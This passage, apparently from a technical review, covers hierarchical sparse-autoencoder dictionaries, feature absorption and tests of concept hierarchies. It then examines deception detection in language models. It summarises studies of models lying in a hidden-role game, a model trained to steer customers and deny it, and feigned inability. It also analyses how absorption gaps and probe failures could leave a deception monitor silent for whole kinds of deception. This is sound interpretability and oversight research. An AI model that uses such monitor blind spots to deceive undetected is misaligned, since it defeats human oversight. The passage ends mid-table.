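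This makes the success on artificial data harder to explain. Each artificial input contained only one or two concepts, so the encoder may have had enough steps to represent parent and child separately. In a language model, many more concepts have to share a limited number of latents, and combining parent and child leaves steps for other concepts.

### The designs compared

| Design | Source of the hierarchy | Hard gate | Depth | Models tested | Absorption |
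|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | Fixed set of sublatents for each top latent | Yes | 2 levels | Gemma 2 2B | Lower than TopK |
| Tree SAE | Assigned in training, according to remaining error | Yes | 2 or 4 levels | GPT-2 small | Lower than TopK, similar to Matryoshka |
| Feature forest (Luo and colleagues) | Most similar latent in the next smaller dictionary | No | 4 levels | Gemma 2 2B | Half that of separate dictionaries at 16,384 latents |
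| HiSAE | Labels at the top, fixed sets of sublatents below | Yes | 2 levels below the labels | Image classifiers | None reported |
| Matching pursuit | None stored; latents chosen in sequence | No | Not fixed | Image models, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | Higher than TopK |

The absorption results come from different layers, widths and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the designs that beat a flat dictionary. They also all concern first letters, so they don't show whether a rarer parent, defined by meaning, fires on all its kinds.

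## Tests of whether a learned hierarchy is one of concepts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), Nils Grandien, David Steinmann and colleagues proposed a test of whether the links in a learned hierarchy join broad concepts to narrower ones. The test doesn't require labelled concepts. They tried it on six dictionary designs for images, and none met all of its requirements.

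### Seven requirements

Grandien and colleagues require the following of a hierarchy:

- **Interpretability:** each latent fires on one recognisable concept.
- **Abstractness:** a child is more specific than its parent, as "tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis".
- **Sibling similarity:** the children of one parent resemble each other.
- **Implication:** when a child fires, its parent fires too.
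- **Dominance:** the parent usually fires at least as strongly as the child.
- **Refinement:** when a parent fires, at least one of its children often fires too.
- **Correlation:** the parent fires more strongly when its active children do.

As the tennis example shows, children can be parts or aspects of the parent as well as kinds of it.

A latent's interpretability score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the images on which it fires, with more weight given to strong firings. A latent for golden retrievers should score higher than one for animals, so the score also measures specificity. The abstractness score is the share of links in which the child is more specific than the parent, and chance would give 50%. On ImageNet's known class hierarchy, it was 94%, so the measure works when the concepts are real.

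### Hard and soft absorption in numbers

Three of the requirements detect absorption:

```
implication = P( parent > 0   |  child > 0 )
dominance   = P( parent ≥ child  |  both > 0 )
correlation = rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child,
              over inputs where at least one child fires
```

Rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The table gives invented activations for five pictures of dogs, with three versions of an "animal" latent:

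| "Dog" latent | "Animal", no absorption | "Animal", hard absorption | "Animal", soft absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Implication** | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| **Dominance** | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| **Correlation** | 1 | −0.71 | −1 |

Under hard absorption, the "animal" latent is off for four of the five dogs. Dominance still looks perfect, because it counts only the one picture on which both latents fire. Under soft absorption, the "animal" latent fires on all five dogs, so implication looks perfect, even though the latent fires most weakly on the clearest dogs.

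Low dominance can also occur without absorption. In an example from Grandien and colleagues, a model may be surer that a picture shows an egg than that it relates to chickens. A child's latent can also be stronger because the refinement it adds is larger than the parent's direction. A negative correlation is harder to explain without absorption, though checking for one misses cases where the child always fires at about the same strength.

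### Building a graph after training

Grandien and colleagues used a method from *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a paper that describes a dictionary for small image patches, to find links in dictionaries that don't store any. The method measures the share of a child's total activation that falls on inputs where the parent also fires. If "dog" fires at 4, 3 and 1 on three inputs, and "animal" fires on the first two, the share is 7/8, or 0.875. Wittenmayer and colleagues accept a link at 0.75, a threshold they chose by looking at the resulting hierarchies, while Grandien and colleagues require 0.9. A latent can have several parents.

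Grandien and colleagues then clean up the graph by dropping very rare latents, very small families and any latent whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary. The last rule removes latents like the one in GPT-2 that seemed to be the parent of almost everything. It wouldn't remove the "time" latent that fired weakly on political words, because the method discounts weak firing by the child but not by the parent.

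How good are links found this way? Wittenmayer and colleagues showed people 990 linked pairs, mixed with 110 random ones, and the raters judged most of the linked pairs to be mostly or fully related. A language model then judged the direction of 1,000 links. The reported accuracy is 80%, but that covers only the 376 pairs in which the judge saw a clear direction:

| Verdict on the link | Number of links |
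|---|---|
| At least one latent has no consistent concept | 273 |
| Both are consistent, but neither is clearly the parent | 351 |
| Clear direction, opposite to the link | 76 |
| Clear direction, same as the link | 300 |

The judge confirmed 30% of the links, but firing together is still informative on average. In flat dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that the more often a parent fired when its child did, the more often both latents also aligned with the child's concept.

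### Results on images

Grandien and colleagues compared a flat TopK dictionary, the H-SAE, matching pursuit, and Matryoshka dictionaries nested by width and by sparsity. The sixth design, EWG-SAE, applies a different sparsity penalty to each group of latents. All had about 6,144 latents. The activation vectors came from CLIP, from DINOv2 (an image model trained without text), and from the image positions inside Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts pictures. For CLIP and DINOv2, they built the graphs from 500,000 images and scored them on another 500,000. These are the average graph sizes for CLIP:

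| Dictionary | Latents in the graph | Latents with children | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested by width | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested by sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies have two levels. Even the flat dictionary contained sensible families, with children that were more specific than their parents and similar to each other. But its parents and children fired at inconsistent strengths, and the parents often fired when none of their children did.

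The Matryoshka dictionary nested by width did better on the firing test, but its latents were barely more coherent than chance, and its children were no more specific than their parents. Hedging may partly explain this, since the dictionary's first prefix had only 96 latents.

Only the dictionary nested by sparsity had a substantial third level. This is surprising because nesting by sparsity can reward absorption when the tightest level has no room for both parent and child. But in this test, the tightest level allowed 64 active latents, as many as the flat dictionary, and the other levels allowed more. This looser limit may have let parents and children fire together. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent firing could be more useful than a sparser one without it.

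Some of that depth may come from latents that nearly duplicate each other. About 1,700 latents, roughly half of those in this graph, overlapped so much with a sibling that both fired on more than half of the images that activated either. There was also only one clear rise in specificity, from the top level to the second.

The H-SAE had the opposite problem to the flat dictionary. Its parents and children fired together consistently, as its design requires, but the coherence of its latents was near random, and almost none of its children were more specific than their parents. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while the top images for one of its children had no visible theme. However, this H-SAE was unusual in having only 361 top latents, of which 32 (about 9%) fired on each image. Muchane and colleagues used 16,384 top latents for language, which would make the share 0.2%.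 Parents that fire as often as this H-SAE's may be harder to divide into kinds.

Matching pursuit produced no graph on CLIP because similar latents rarely fired together. Grandien and colleagues built one by comparing activation strengths instead, but the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of links. On average, a parent fired on 12% of its child's inputs, yet dominance was 94%. The hard-absorption column above shows the same pattern. This agrees with the high absorption others found for matching pursuit in language models.

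Soft absorption appeared in every design that produced a graph on CLIP. The average correlation was positive, but each dictionary had many families in which the parent weakened as its children grew stronger. The trends were similar for all three sources of activation vectors, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problem to dictionary training rather than the models.

### What the test can miss

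The graph is built from the same firing patterns that absorption distorts. In the invented example, the hard-absorbed "animal" latent fires on only 1/15 of the "dog" latent's total activation, far below the threshold of 0.9. The method would draw no link between them, so the worst case of absorption would be missing from the graph and would not lower any score. A small graph could mean heavy absorption or few nested concepts. Only the H-SAE avoids this selection effect, because its links are part of its design. Changing the threshold altered the size of the graphs and some of the scores, but the comparison between designs stayed much the same.

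Using one vector for a whole picture can also make one concept look like the parent of another because they appear in the same pictures, as cows and fields do. Wittenmayer and colleagues worked with patches for this reason. The CLIP and DINOv2 results have this weakness, while the Gemma 4 vectors describe patches.

The similarity scores also depend on which pictures the encoder places close together. In CLIP, one parent latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for all of them. If CLIP's embeddings place these pictures close together, the family will pass the test as coherent. Grandien and colleagues therefore recommend that people inspect the hierarchies as well.

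### A comparable test on text

The designers of hierarchical dictionaries for language models mostly supported their claims about meaning with examples. The H-SAE has to choose a sublatent even where none fits, and some of its examples suggest that this causes a problem like the one on images. For the word "Bayesian", Muchane and colleagues show a latent for mathematical terms firing with a sublatent whose activation is only about 0.0001. A test that counts any activation above zero would record this as a parent and child firing together.

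Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, ran the closest equivalent on text. They trained several designs on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, sampled 800 single-parent links from each, and gave a language model the labels and example passages for both latents. The judge, which did not know which design a link came from, decided whether the child's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the parent's. The comparison includes their own design, AG-SAE, which lets a latent have up to three parents and uses the links to guide training:

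| Dictionary | Absorption score for first letters | Links judged meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 9% | 77% |
| Flat dictionaries, links added afterwards | 51% | 69% |
| Feature forest (Luo and colleagues) | 10% | 57% |
| Matryoshka, one parent per latent | 13% | 24% |
| Tree SAE | 5% | 23% |

The Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the fewest meaningful links, while the flat dictionaries had by far the most absorption and the second most meaningful links. A low absorption score is therefore poor evidence that a hierarchy is one of concepts. The flat dictionaries can combine high absorption with meaningful links because the links connect four separately trained dictionaries of different sizes. A parent in one dictionary and a child in another don't count toward the same limit on active latents, so absorption within each dictionary need not make the links between them less meaningful.

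The figure for the Tree SAE conflicts with the claim by Cao and colleagues that it learns far more true parent-child pairs than other designs. But Cao and colleagues judged pairs by the latents' directions, while Shen and colleagues had a judge compare meanings. The Tree SAE does not check meanings when it assigns parents.

The Matryoshka figure may be too low. Shen and colleagues found the Matryoshka links with the same measure Bussmann and colleagues used to draw their trees. Cao and colleagues compared four such measures on Tree SAEs and found the fewest true pairs with this one.

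Shen and colleagues also measured how well a parent's contribution to the reconstruction predicts its child's. Nearly 100% of AG-SAE's links passed, compared with 25% of the Tree SAE's, but this measure suits some designs better than others. If a child's direction is a pure refinement, perpendicular to its parent's, the parent can't predict the child's contribution and the link fails. Park and colleagues say models arrange nested concepts this way. In one Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues found that children were nearly perpendicular to the parents that always fired with them, with an average absolute cosine of 0.044. AG-SAE selects its links with nearly the same criterion as the test, though on different data. The judgements of meaning are a fairer comparison because they play no part in training AG-SAE, but they come from a single language model, in a study by the designers of the winning method.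 The study also leaves out the H-SAE, so there is no text result to compare directly with its poor result on images.

AG-SAE also provides some evidence on concepts with several parents, such as phishing. About 24% of its latents that had any parent had more than one, and the judge accepted 75% of the multi-parent links it was shown. The standard for these links was looser, however. The parents only had to cover the child's meaning jointly, whereas deception and cybercrime each contain all of phishing. In an example that Shen and colleagues picked for its clear legal vocabulary, a latent for appellants had three parents: appeals in court, words such as "appeal", and the parties to a lawsuit. At least one of the three parents was inactive on 42 of the 484 tokens where the child fired.

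## Deception as a broad concept

Anyone can check whether a word starts with S, so researchers can count the words that an "S" latent misses. To count what a "deception" latent misses, they would first have to decide what counts as deception and find out what the model believes. The model may also represent each kind of deception differently, with no single parent concept for a latent to represent.

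### A definition and its kinds

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. It seems natural to include maintaining a false belief that the person already holds.

Suppose a sales assistant has read that a car's brakes failed this year's safety test, and a customer asks whether the car is safe. The assistant could deceive the customer in several ways:

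- **Lying:** "The brakes passed this year's test."
- **Misleading with truths:** "The brakes got top marks last year."
- **Omission:** It reports the good results for the tyres and airbags and leaves out the brakes.
- **Feigned inability:** "I don't have access to the test results."
- **Flattery against its own judgement:** The customer remarks that the brakes seem excellent, and the assistant agrees.

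These kinds overlap. The feigned inability is also a lie, and so is the flattery.

Many detectors target something other than deception. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Neither concept contains the other, since the remark about last year's marks deceives without a falsehood, and a story that the user asked for can include falsehoods without being deceptive. Even a perfect falsehood detector would therefore miss misleading truths and omissions. An overseer can get around this by asking a follow-up question, such as "Did you leave out anything important?", because the model then has to lie to keep hiding the failed test.

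Smith and colleagues also distinguish deliberate deception from conditioned responses. If developers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, the model may have learned only a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector for one may not work on the other.

### Borderline cases

| Case | Does the model believe its statement is false? | Is it trying to mislead someone? |
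|---|---|---|
| A character lies in a story that the user asked for | Yes, if the question applies to fiction at all | No |
| The model plays a flat-earther on instruction | Its usual assistant persona would | Not the person who gave the instruction |
| The model gets a date wrong | No | No |
| The model explains how phishing works | No | No |
| A prompt tells the model that it is a different model, and it repeats this | Possibly not | Possibly not |

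Researchers disagree most about role play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's claims as lies when it plays a flat-earther, because they contradict what it says as an ordinary assistant and because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. In one of its datasets, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) instead counts true statements as lies when the model has been told to play a dishonest person, because the user expects false statements. A detector that followed one of these rules would mislabel the other's cases.

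Text about deception is also different from deception by a model. A model that processes a novel about an unfaithful husband isn't deceiving anyone, and "The brakes passed this year's test" can be a lie without mentioning deception. Latents are labelled from the passages that activate them most strongly, and a story about betrayal is much easier to recognise in those passages than a calm false statement. A latent labelled "deception" may therefore represent the topic rather than the act. A dictionary trained on ordinary documents will also have many such stories in its training data and few, if any, cases of the model deceiving a user.

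### Finding out what a model believes

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a claim, though each has weaknesses: the claim is clearly stated in the conversation, the model outputs it when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise, or the model's training required it to learn the claim.

A conversation is good evidence about deception only if the model takes it seriously. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, in which a secret agent hides a security breach from the President. Gemini gave the false answer, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it added stage directions, such as a description of the agent's posture, as if it were writing fiction.

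A model's answer under neutral conditions may not carry over to another prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They conclude the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed, which would make its false answers honest. But after MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

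Even a model trained to hold a secret and lie about it may not believe what it was trained to deny. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of such models in *Did you lie?* and found further reasons to doubt that they always hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. Their detector separated these false denials from true denials of other goals almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. For free-tier customers, whom the model treated normally, the figure for the same denials fell to 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona doesn't believe it has the goal.

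That explanation is plausible, but it makes a detector's failures hard to prove. When a detector misses a statement labeled as a lie, either the detector has failed or the label is wrong, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Three ways a model could represent deception

Suppose for now that the labels are right. The model might have one direction that is present in every kind of deception. Its kinds might instead overlap in places without having anything common to all of them, or they might be entirely separate. The table gives an invented example of each, with honest answers at zero. The last two columns give the scores of a probe that uses the vector for lying as its direction:

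| Hypothesis | Lying | Omission | Flattery | Lying probe on omission | Lying probe on flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Overlapping kinds | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Separate kinds | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A wide flat dictionary could look much the same in all three cases, because it would tend to have one latent for each kind of deception and none for deception in general. If the kinds share a direction, the L1 penalty favours a single latent for lying over separate latents for deception and lying, as it does for any nested pair. The penalty also favours one latent per kind when the kinds overlap, unless their components often occur apart. Separate kinds need only one latent each. If there is a shared direction and some kinds have no latent of their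 own, a "deception" latent may remain but fire only on those kinds, which is absorption.

A narrow dictionary may instead learn a latent that averages the kinds of deception, weighted towards the most common. That latent could look like a parent concept even if the kinds only overlap.

What a hierarchical dictionary learns should depend more on which hypothesis is true. If the kinds of deception share a direction, a parent latent could represent it and child latents could add the refinements. This is not guaranteed, because a Matryoshka dictionary may put a rare parent and its children in the same group. If the kinds overlap, omission shares one component with lying and another with flattery, so it needs two parents, but a tree allows only one. If the kinds are separate, they have no true parent, though a gated dictionary might still place them under a broad latent that happens to fire at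 the same time, such as one for conversations with customers.

### Do probes carry over from one kind to another?

Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, because dictionaries could hide the difference between the hypotheses. If a probe trained on one kind of deception detects another, the two kinds must have something in common. A failure to detect the other kind is harder to interpret, because the two may still share a direction. In the shared-direction example, a probe that uses only the second coordinate detects every lie but misses every other kind of deception.

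Training a probe on all kinds of deception together doesn't show which hypothesis is right either, because a probe along (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every kind in the table a positive score under all three.

Ying and colleagues ran both tests on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others but was close to chance on sycophantic lies, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. Some of those switches may have been honest deference to an expert, which could explain part of the probes' poor results.

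A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this to confirm that general directions exist, but they also suggest that such a direction may simply be a sum of specific ones, as in the example above.

Ying and colleagues' erasure experiments are more informative. The team removed the directions that predict one type of truth and retrained the probes on the other types. The retrained probes still worked on some types but failed completely on others, depending on what had been removed and on the training data. One would expect this if different groups of types share different directions. The team concludes that general, partly shared and specific directions coexist.

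The overlap also depends on how developers train the model. In the version of Llama 70B without chat training, probes for factual truth detected sycophantic lies with a ROC-AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. A detector that catches sycophantic lies in one version of a model may therefore miss them in the next.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, looked at kinds of deception more directly. They worked with Gemma 2 9B and a type of probe introduced by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025. Such a probe learns to tell whether the model has been told to be honest or deceptive while it repeats the same factual statement. Natarajan and colleagues wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and partial truths, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

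| Test data | General probe | Best of the 16 specific probes |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the prompt explicitly asks for | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Feigned inability on tests | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK questions on known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The right-hand column is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each kind and used the probe meant for that kind. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it was among the three best probes for only eight.

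The probes' scores also suggest partial overlap. Scores for evasion, exaggeration, white lies and three other kinds were strongly correlated, at 0.85 on average. The probes for overt lies, concealment and partial truths belonged to a looser group with an average correlation of 0.53, and the probe for counterfeits belonged to no group. There is little other evidence on deception without false statements, but these results suggest that the model's representations of such deception and of lying partly overlap.

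*Rift* (2026) gives the most optimistic result. In models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, a probe trained on lies in English detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German perfectly. But the models had been told to lie in every case, so the result covers only one kind of deception.

### What else the probes detect

A probe can generalize to new data for the wrong reason. Natarajan and colleagues found that the general probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

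von Klinski and colleagues tested this more systematically. They collected answers from models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and paired them with the same models' correct answers as ordinary assistants. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated the two well, with ROC-AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. However, the prompts alone gave away which answers were false. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually rated the true answer as the lie.

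One likely reason is that many probes detect disobedience. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception had given reversed results elsewhere.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the characters' answers, and still 0.98 when both answers followed the same prompt. So some earlier failures came from poor training data rather than from the lack of a shared direction. But the new probe detects statements that contradict what the model would normally say, and nobody has tested it on omissions or misleading truths.

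Hollinsworth and colleagues also got good results from broader training. Their dataset has about 163,000 conversations, mostly with lies that contradict something stated earlier. Probes trained on it detected false answers that models developed in China gave on politically sensitive topics, with ROC-AUCs of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. The probes also did well on a test similar to sycophancy, in which a hint led the model to abandon an answer it had given ten times out of ten.

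This seems to contradict the near-chance results of Ying and colleagues, but the methods differ. For the hint test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it would have given the same answer without help. They then filled in "yes" and "no" as the reply and compared the probe's scores. The probe therefore only has to recognise a false reply to a direct question, whatever kind of deception came before. This may be a good way to catch deception, but it is weak evidence that a direction was already present in the original answer. In larger models, the model's own probabilities for the two replies worked about as well as the best probe.

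The probe results best fit the view that the kinds of deception overlap. If the kinds were entirely separate, it would be hard to explain how often a probe trained on one kind works on another. All kinds may still share a single direction, but a convincing test would train a probe on every kind except one, such as omission, and then try it on the kind left out.

### Latents labelled "deception"

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents with such labels fire when a model lies. They wrote a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. The model leads the minority side, the other players ask it directly which side it is on, and it can win only if they elect it. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

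For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues looked up Gemma Scope latents with relevant labels. Those for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", falsehoods in political speech and misinformation in the news did not activate during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy activated reliably. The same pattern appeared in some examples in which a simulated stockbroker hid insider trading from a manager.

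They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning more than 100 hand-picked latents up or down. Turning down latents for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, but turning down any single latent for deception didn't stop the lies. This is weaker evidence than the silence, because a direction can reveal deception without controlling it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports such a gap between detection and control. Ying and colleagues similarly found that steering with their general truth direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with most of the specific directions increased it.

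DeLeeuw and colleagues' study is small, with many models playing only a few games, and it reports no firing rates. They prompted the models to play ruthlessly to win a game in which everyone expects lies, so the models may have treated lying as part of a role.

Latents chosen without regard to labels worked better. In 149 insider-trading prompts, overall activation patterns separated the cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. But making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it, and the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation". These latents may simply have reflected the topic of the answers.

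Absorption could explain why the "deception" latents were inactive, but the labels might instead describe a topic, or the model might have no general direction for deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't try to distinguish between these explanations. One way to do so would be to train a probe on true and false claims about the model's side in the same game, then check which latents contribute to the probe's direction when the "deception" latents are inactive. If absorption is responsible, a few narrow latents should supply that direction, much as the latent for "short" supplied the direction for S, and the "deception" latents should supply it for other kinds of lie. If the labels describe a topic, the "deception" latents should fire on honest discussions of betrayal and contribute little to the probe's direction on any lie.

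## What gaps in a broad latent do to a monitor

Suppose an overseer finds a latent whose strongest examples all show a model deceiving someone, and sets an alarm to go off whenever it fires. The worry is that the alarm would stay silent for whole kinds of deception. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The model has a feature for deception in general, which is present in every kind.
2. A flat dictionary switches the "deception" latent off wherever a common kind of deception has a latent of its own.
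3. The overseer checks the latent by reading its strongest examples, and these can't show what it misses.
4. No other way of reading the dictionary recovers the missed cases.

Gaps like these are worse than random errors. Suppose a latent catches 55% of deceptive messages and a model sends ten of them. If the misses were random, the chance of at least one alarm would be above 99.9%. But if the latent never fires on lies, and the model deceives only by lying, the alarm never sounds, however often the model lies. An overseer needs to know the recall for each kind of deception, because a latent with 55% recall overall can still miss every message of one kind.

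### Is there a broad latent to silence?

Premise 1 is uncertain because the probe results best fit the hypothesis that kinds of deception overlap but don't all share one direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found similar evidence in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, where they trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive role play and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its ROC-AUC was 0.87 for denials of insider trading, 0.71 for reports that conceal it, and 0.61 for deliberately poor test answers.

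They then took the 100 main directions of variation in the role-play data and searched for a small subset that would make the same training transfer better. With about 15 directions, the score for concealing reports rose to 0.93, and with about 14, the score for poor test answers rose to 0.83. Role play therefore has something in common with each of the other kinds. But the search used labelled examples of the kind being detected, and only five directions appeared in more than one of the three selected sets.

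If premise 1 is false, the model has no general feature to absorb, so absorption can't explain why the latent fails to fire. The overseer still misses some kinds of deception, because the latent fires only for others. But the remedy is different, because a hierarchical dictionary can't learn a parent feature that the model doesn't have.

Premise 2 rests on the derivation of absorption and on measurements for first letters, and nobody has measured the effect for deception. Absorption requires a child latent, so it would not affect the alarm if deception were too rare in the training data for its kinds, such as lying, to have their own latents. But a dictionary that lacks those latents may also lack one for deception itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that dictionaries recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data,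 so a latent labelled "deception" may not match any feature of the model.

The gaps also may not match the kinds of deception an overseer would think to list. Suppose a model has features for deception and for Mondays. Neither contains the other, but they sometimes occur together. A dictionary with room for three latents can learn "deception, but not on a Monday", "Monday, without deception" and "deception on a Monday". These reconstruct every combination exactly, and using one latent instead of two on an input with both features lowers the sparsity penalty, as in ordinary absorption. The first latent might then pass a test for deception that covers lies, omissions and flattery, but still be inactive whenever the Monday feature is present.

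### What the strongest examples leave out

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. They didn't test whether a French latent had absorbed the concept, but someone who read only the English examples would have had no reason to expect the gap.

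A larger dictionary is unlikely to help. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new passages similar to a latent's examples, and found that the average share of these passages that activated the latent fell steadily as dictionaries got larger.

However, an overseer can look beyond the strongest examples. With labelled cases of each kind of deception, recall is easy to measure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a monitor that looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. It lists nine separate error rates, four for false alarms on different kinds of harmless traffic and five for missed attacks, including attacks in long prompts and in multi-turn conversations. A latent that was off for one kind of attack would have a miss rate near 100% for that kind.

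This reply weakens premise 3 considerably for known kinds of deception, but it can't reveal a gap in a kind that nobody has listed. It also depends on labelling cases as deceptive, which requires knowing what the model believed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid both problems by using artificial data, but they can compute recall only for features they invented.

### Four ways to read the dictionary

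When a narrow latent absorbs deception, the dictionary's output still contains information about deception, but an overseer may not be able to extract it.

Take an invented dictionary that has fully absorbed lying. Let f1 be the direction for deception and f2 what lying adds to it. The "deception" latent points along f1, and the "lying" latent along f1 + f2, scaled to length one. A third latent stands for stories about betrayal, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with f1. Four readings of this dictionary give:

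| Message | "Deception" latent | "Deception" or "lying" latent | Probe trained on latents | Sum along f1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, which has no latent of its own | 1 | fires | 1 | 1 |
| A lie | 0 | fires | 1 | 1 |
| An honest summary of a novel about betrayal | 0 | off | 0 | 0.6 |

A monitor that watches only the broad "lying" latent misses a lie if a narrower latent fires in its place. An alarm that goes off when any latent in the family fires catches the lie, but only if the overseer knows which latents belong to the family. The "lying" latent is easy to identify from the examples that activate it, but a latent for deception on Mondays might look like a latent for dates.

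A probe trained on latents assigns each latent a weight, here 1 for "deception", 0.71 for "lying" and 0 for stories. Learning these weights requires labelled examples that include lies, so the probe's recall depends on which kinds of deception the examples cover.

The last column adds up what every latent contributes along the parent's direction d:

```
sum over latents of  z_l · (d_l · d)   =   (x̂ − c) · d
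```

Here z_l and d_l are a latent's activation and decoder direction, x̂ is the reconstruction, and c is the decoder's constant offset. For the lie, the "lying" latent fires at 1.41 and its direction has a dot product of 0.71 with f1, so it contributes 1 to the sum. The sum still detects the parent concept after absorption because the child's decoder direction includes the parent's. Chanin and colleagues describe a looser absorption measure that uses a closely related sum. In their example of "short", a sum over all latents would have detected the missed case.

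Premise 4 is therefore false in principle. In practice, computing the sum requires a direction d, and the obvious source is a linear probe trained on labelled activation vectors. But an overseer who has such a probe can apply it directly to the activation vector, which avoids the dictionary's reconstruction error.

The alternative is to use the "deception" latent's own decoder direction, which can be obtained without labels. In the theory of absorption, that direction stays pure even when the encoder has a gap. The main difficulty is interference. The novel scores 0.6 in the table, although nobody is deceiving anyone, because its direction overlaps with f1. The overseer therefore needs a threshold, and choosing a good one takes some labelled cases. The method also fails if the latent represents deception as a topic, or if the kinds of deception share no direction.

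In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a trained version of this last reading. They compared two probes for harmful intent in users' requests, one on Gemma 2 9B's activation vectors and one on the dictionary's reconstructions of them. On new requests from the training datasets, the probe on reconstructions scored only about 0.002 lower. On requests from other datasets, which included unfamiliar attempts to disguise the intent, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after further training of the dictionary on conversations. The reconstructions had lost some information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases, where a monitor is most likely to need it.

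### What wider coverage costs

Using a family of latents is the simplest fix, since it requires only the latents' labels. But it produces more false alarms, which matter a great deal when deception is rare.

In the following invented example, one message in 1,000 is deceptive, so a million messages contain 1,000 deceptive ones. The "deception" latent catches 55% of them and fires on 0.1% of honest messages. The overseer then adds 20 narrow latents, each of which also fires on 0.1% of honest messages, and together the 21 latents catch 95% of the deception:

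| Alarm | Deceptive messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deception" latent alone | 550 | 999 | 36% |
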